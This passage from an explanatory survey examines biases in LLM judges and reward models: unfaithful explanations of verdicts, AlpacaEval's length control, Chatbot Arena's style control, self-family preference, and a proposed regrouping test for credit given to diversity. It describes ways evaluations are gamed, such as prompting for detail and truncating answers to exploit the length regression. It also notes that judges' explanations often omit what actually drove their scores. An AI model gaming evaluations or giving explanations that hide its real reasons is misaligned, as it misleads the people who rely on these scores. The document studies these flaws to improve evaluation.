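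The instructions may partly explain why the judges didn't mention the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a brief account of why the chosen text was better, and a date is a weak reason to call a text better. All six judges are also well behind current models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used the same two measures and also found that labels shifted verdicts, though none of its judges' explanations mentioned the labels.

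Unlike these labels, variety is part of the text and an ordinary thing to praise. If rich vocabulary influenced a judge, its explanation might well mention that. But the explanation might also praise the vocabulary of a story the judge preferred for its plot, so an evaluator can't infer the cause of the preference from the explanation.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages as evidence, and must then base its scores on those notes alone, without changing them. In tests on summaries, this made verdicts and explanations less sensitive to misleading labels. It would probably reduce the influence of variety less, because variety can already affect the judge while it writes the notes.

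### From prediction to cause

A feature may predict verdicts without affecting them. Concrete answers may also be more accurate or complete, so the judges could be rewarding real quality that the voters missed. Wedgwood and colleagues say they hold the other features constant when estimating each effect, but their formula controls only for length, so an effect attributed to one feature can come from another that often accompanies it.

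In their results, GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. Some of this apparent favouritism towards its own model family may be a preference about refusals, because in about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, the two answers also differed on the feature for refusing harmful requests.

Finding a signal for variety inside a judge would not show that the judge used it. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 50 open models on pairs designed so that the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on their internal activity reached 84.6%, so the judges evidently contained information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

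Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of that activity that represented length, their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, while agreement with human labels stayed about the same. Researchers could try this with variety, but only on models whose internals they can access.

For other judges, the decisive test is to edit the text. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for three reward models. They added the suspected feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. If any change in the right direction counts as a pass, random changes would pass both about 25% of the time. He and colleagues also trained an explainer on the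 results of such tests, and its explanations passed both 38% to 48% of the time. A plausible account of why one text scored higher is therefore often wrong, at least for reward models.

Rewriting can itself change a score, whatever feature the editor meant to add. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. Applied to concreteness, this means making two rewrites of each answer, one more concrete (x₊) and one that only rephrases it (x₀). If J is the judge's score and H is the average rating from people using the same rubric, then

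unrequested credit = [J(x₊) − J(x₀)] − [H(x₊) − H(x₀)].

Suppose the judge rates the more concrete version 0.5 points higher and people rate it only 0.1 points higher. The judge has given the change 0.4 points more than people did. Without the human ratings, a real improvement would look like bias. The same test would work for variety if the two rewrites were equally long.

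## Length control in AlpacaEval, and a matching test for diversity

Rewriting answers and collecting human ratings for each version is expensive, so some leaderboards correct for unrequested criteria statistically, starting with length. The best-known length correction is AlpacaEval's. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares chatbots on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads the chatbot's answer and a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

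AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people also seemed to favour longer answers. But the benchmark turned out to be easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible", and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

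### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues kept the judge and its verdicts. They fitted a regression to the verdicts to estimate how much length contributed, then recalculated each win rate without that contribution. In slightly simplified notation, the regression is

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ × γ), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

θ is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length matters. The tanh function flattens out, so once an answer is much longer than its rival, further words add little. The last term allows for the instruction: γ is its difficulty for the baseline, and ψ is how differently that difficulty affects the chatbot.

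The correction sets ΔL to zero, which removes the middle term:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of logistic(θ + ψ × γ).

This is the regression's estimate of how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose, ignoring the instruction term, that θ is −0.5 and φ is 1. When the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.76 and the chance of winning is 56%, compared with 38% at equal length.

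The table shows win rates before and after the correction, for chatbots that Dubois and colleagues asked for concise, ordinary or detailed answers.

| Chatbot | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
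| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Even after the length correction, asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score by five points, enough to match GPT-4's ordinary answers. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include useful information that a shorter one leaves out.

Dubois and colleagues fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each chatbot, so that adding a new one doesn't change the existing scores. The estimate of φ therefore depends on how that chatbot's results vary with length across instructions. A developer could exploit this by cutting every answer to a few characters, except strong ones about as long as the baseline's. Because the short answers would lose and the full-length ones would win, the regression would predict a high win rate at equal length. GPT-4 answers cut in this way had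 a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the chatbot before it attributes them to length, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Rankings and agreement with people

On the March 2024 leaderboard, length control moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose five places, and its win rate went from 29.0% to 40.4%. The biggest losses were among open models trained on preference data. One from the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

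The corrected ranking was also closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of 0.91 across 20 top models. Models of similar ability are harder to rank, so 0.91 doesn't conflict with 0.98. But LMSYS gave no figure for the raw win rate, so we can't tell from its comparison whether length control helps among strong models.

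Chatbot Arena voters also like long answers. The length correction removes all of the judge's credit for length, including any that voters would give. The judge's agreement with the voters still rose, which suggests that it had been rewarding length more than they did.

According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, the AlpacaEval leaderboard was last officially updated on December 27, 2024, and includes no models from 2025 or 2026. It still lists both raw and length-controlled win rates. The highest length-controlled win rate, 86.46%, belongs to an entry whose creators designed it to show that the benchmark can be gamed, so the judge could still be exploited after length control.

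### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

P(a beats b) = logistic(s_a − s_b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s is a chatbot's strength. The z terms compare the two answers' length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight voters give to one of these features. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, the weights are the same for every chatbot. The length feature is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

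With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length mattered much more than any formatting feature.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that length may correlate with real quality. For example, when a chatbot explains its reasoning, the answer gets longer and may also get better. They planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

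The site, now called Arena, still uses this kind of correction. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind its leaderboards, includes the extension for style features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes from a new kind of battle that starts mid-conversation. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

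Other versions control for different features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control on another leaderboard of user preferences. The features Arena describes do not include variety, but in principle it could be added. Dubois and colleagues say that their regression can take other biases as additional terms, and style features in Arena's version can be as complicated as the evaluator likes.

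### Why the regression works poorly for diversity

Adding a regression term for variety within a text is feasible because each answer has its own level of variety, just as it has its own length, and that level changes from prompt to prompt. But when the evaluator compares generation methods and one is designed to raise diversity, the method largely determines the diversity, and the regression can't easily separate their effects.

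Take the two invented methods from the start, a plain one with a diversity of 0.2 and a varied one with 0.6. The judge scores the varied method 0.2 points higher. If each method has the same diversity on every prompt, all of these explanations fit the scores equally well:

| True quality gap (varied minus plain) | Credit per unit of diversity, λ | Credit from the diversity gap of 0.4 | Measured gap |
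|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| −0.2 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| +0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The regression can distinguish between them only if diversity also varies a good deal within each method. Suppose each score has a random error of one point and diversity has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each method. With 100 prompts per method, the standard error of λ is 1 / (√200 × 0.05), or about 1.4. Multiplying by the diversity gap of 0.4 gives a 95% uncertainty of about ±1.1 points in the correction, far more than the gap it is meant to correct. If diversity varied four times as much within each method, the uncertainty would be a quarter as large.

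The correction also has to extrapolate when applied to diversity. A chatbot with long answers will still give some that are about as long as the baseline's, so some verdicts compare answers of nearly equal length. But XTC raised the share of distinct word pairs on every prompt in its main test, so an estimate for equal diversity would describe a situation that never occurred. Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, which averages a chatbot's results separately over the instructions where its answers were longer than the baseline's and those where they were shorter. This becomes unstable when one group has too few answers, and if the groups were split by diversity, one would be empty for a method that is always more varied than its rival.

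An evaluator could create more variation by running each method at several temperatures. But temperature also affects quality, as the incoherent stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study showed, so the estimate of λ would include that effect.

Natural variation between prompts can mislead in the same way. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) describes a system that answers an open-ended question ten times, each time searching the web for a viewpoint it hasn't covered yet. An LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, evidence, consistency and relevance. Across questions, more diverse answers tended to score lower. A regression could turn this into a negative λ, as though the judge penalized diversity. But when Hu, Tandon and Arora examined 30 of the system's low-quality answers, 40% had partly drifted away from what the user wanted, so the judge was right to mark those down.

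Comparing different methods doesn't help either. The table gives some of their results for GPT-5-mini on everyday open-ended questions, with diversity measured as the average difference in meaning between answers.

| Method | Diversity | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 0.100 | 4.58 |
| One answer after another, each meant to be new | 0.176 | 4.45 |
| DIVERGE | 0.269 | 4.34 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.417 | 3.60 |
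| One list of ten points | 0.446 | 3.42 |

Quality is 1.16 points lower for the list than for separate answers, and diversity is 0.346 higher, which would give a λ of about −3.4. But the rubric included evidence, and a point in a list of ten probably has less room for it than a full answer, so this λ should not be read as the judge's attitude to diversity.

Correcting for diversity could remove too much, even if its effect is estimated precisely. If a method makes stories better by steering the model away from stock phrases, the improvement comes through variety, and setting the diversity difference to zero removes that improvement along with any undeserved credit. Length control has a milder form of this problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much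 information the answer contains. A user who wants that information would object to a correction that ignored it. The loss could be larger with diversity, because the improvement from variety may be the whole reason for using the method.

### Holding the texts fixed

Changing the design of a comparison can sometimes separate effects that a regression can't. *Who Judges Matters*, cited in the discussion of predictable text for its finding about judges' own model families, is a good example. It had judges from four families compare answers from the same four families, but no judge evaluated its own answers. The comparisons covered 194 prompts and were run in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total.

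The obvious measure of family preference, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, also reflects the strength of the family's answers. If b is that strength and g is the extra support from the family's own judge, the measure equals (4/3) × (b + g). Across the four families, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength. Qwen's judge looked heavily biased and Yi's not at all, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

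The paper kept the answers the same and changed the judge, to test whether Qwen's answers got more support from Qwen's judge than from the other three. Strength then cancels out, leaving (4/3) × g. In the table, support is the percentage of comparisons won, and a pair counts as half a win if the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. The first measure for Llama and Gemma follows from the published averages.

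| Family | Support from own judge | Support from the other judges | First measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own model families equally. The average effect, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a length-controlled AlpacaEval top ten, so rankings that correct for length can still depend on the judge.

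Comparing judges wouldn't reveal a preference for diversity that they all share, because whatever the judges have in common cancels out, along with the strength of the answers. To estimate λ for a single judge, an evaluator has to hold the judge fixed and vary some property of the texts.

Hu, Tandon and Arora did this for formatting, to check whether the judge simply liked how DIVERGE organizes its answers around explicit viewpoints. They removed viewpoint labels, section headings and similar cues from every method's answers and had the same judge score them again. The scores didn't change significantly, and the comparison between methods stayed much the same. This is more direct evidence than a regression would give, but they don't report the size of the changes, so it isn't clear how large an effect the test could have missed. The stripped answers also kept their varied content, so the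 test doesn't measure whether the judge gives credit for diversity.

An editor can delete an answer's headings without changing what it says, but can't remove the variety from a story as cleanly. The diversity of a set of texts, however, depends on which texts are included, so an evaluator can change it by swapping texts without editing any of them.

### Regrouping the same texts

The test needs several texts for one prompt that fall into clear groups. Metaphors about time would do, since Jiang and colleagues found that most models compare time either to a river or to a weaver. It has four steps:

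1. The judge scores each text singly, several times, and the evaluator averages the scores.
2. The evaluator arranges the texts into sets of similar ones, all with the same average score.
3. The evaluator rearranges the same texts into varied sets, again with that average.
4. The judge reads each set and rates its quality, with instructions to consider only how good the individual texts are.

The numbers below are invented. When the judge reads each metaphor on its own, the two river metaphors score 7.2 and 6.8 out of 10, and the two weaver metaphors get the same scores.

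| Set | Average single score | Diversity | Judge's quality rating for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| River 1 and river 2 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Weaver 1 and weaver 2 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| River 1 and weaver 2 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| River 2 and weaver 1 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

The similar sets average 7.2 and the varied ones 7.6. The texts are identical, so the difference must come from how they are grouped, and

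λ = (7.6 − 7.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.0.

Each metaphor appears once in a similar set and once in a varied one, so if the judge overrates river 1, the averages for both kinds of set rise equally. This would not hold if an evaluator instead chose different texts with matching scores. A judge that underrates unusual writing might give 7 to a text that deserves 8, and the varied sets would then be better than the similar ones despite their equal scores.

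The estimate can correct a comparison in which the judge rated whole sets from two methods. Suppose the plain method's sets score 7.2 with a diversity of 0.2, and the varied method's sets score 7.4 with a diversity of 0.6. The varied method seems to be 0.2 points ahead. But the diversity gap of 0.4 accounts for 0.4 points of credit, so the corrected gap is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the plain method's texts are slightly better.

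This correction is also more precise than the regression, because the evaluator creates the difference in diversity instead of relying on differences that happen to occur. With the same random error of one point per rating and the same 200 ratings, spread over 50 prompts, the correction would have an uncertainty of about ±0.28 points, compared with ±1.1 for the regression. That is still larger than the corrected gap in the example, and the two methods' scores add more error. Reducing the correction's uncertainty to ±0.1 would take roughly 1,500 ratings.

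If the judge can score single texts, comparing those scores is simpler, since set diversity can't affect them. Regrouping is useful when set ratings already exist, or when the raters are people who can't easily be asked to score every text again. With the min-p stories, for example, regrouping could show whether people marked near-copies down for the repetition or for duller prose.

If the judge is told in the last step only to rate "the quality of the set", it may reasonably count variety as part of quality, and λ will then include credit that the rubric allows. Running the test again with instructions that exclude variety would show how much of the credit disappears. Some may remain, since telling a judge to consider only the stated criterion barely helped in Hu, Gao and colleagues' experiments.

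A single λ may also be too simple, because raters might object strongly to near-copies but not care whether a set is moderately or very diverse. The contrast between the min-p and DivLM ratings hints at this. An evaluator should therefore test sets at several levels of diversity, including those the two methods produce. The sets should also have a similar spread of scores, as they do in the example, in case the judge bases its rating mainly on the best or worst text. The evaluator should also randomize the order of texts within each set.

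Regrouping can't detect credit for features of individual texts, such as rich vocabulary or an unusual plot, because every text appears in both arrangements. Detecting it requires rewriting the texts.

Lee and colleagues built sets of mathematics solutions that are equally accurate but differ in variety, and these would also suit this test. An evaluator could ask a judge to estimate the share of correct solutions in each set, which would show whether it credits variety without being asked to. Because the true share is known, the evaluator wouldn't need the judge's own scores to match the sets.
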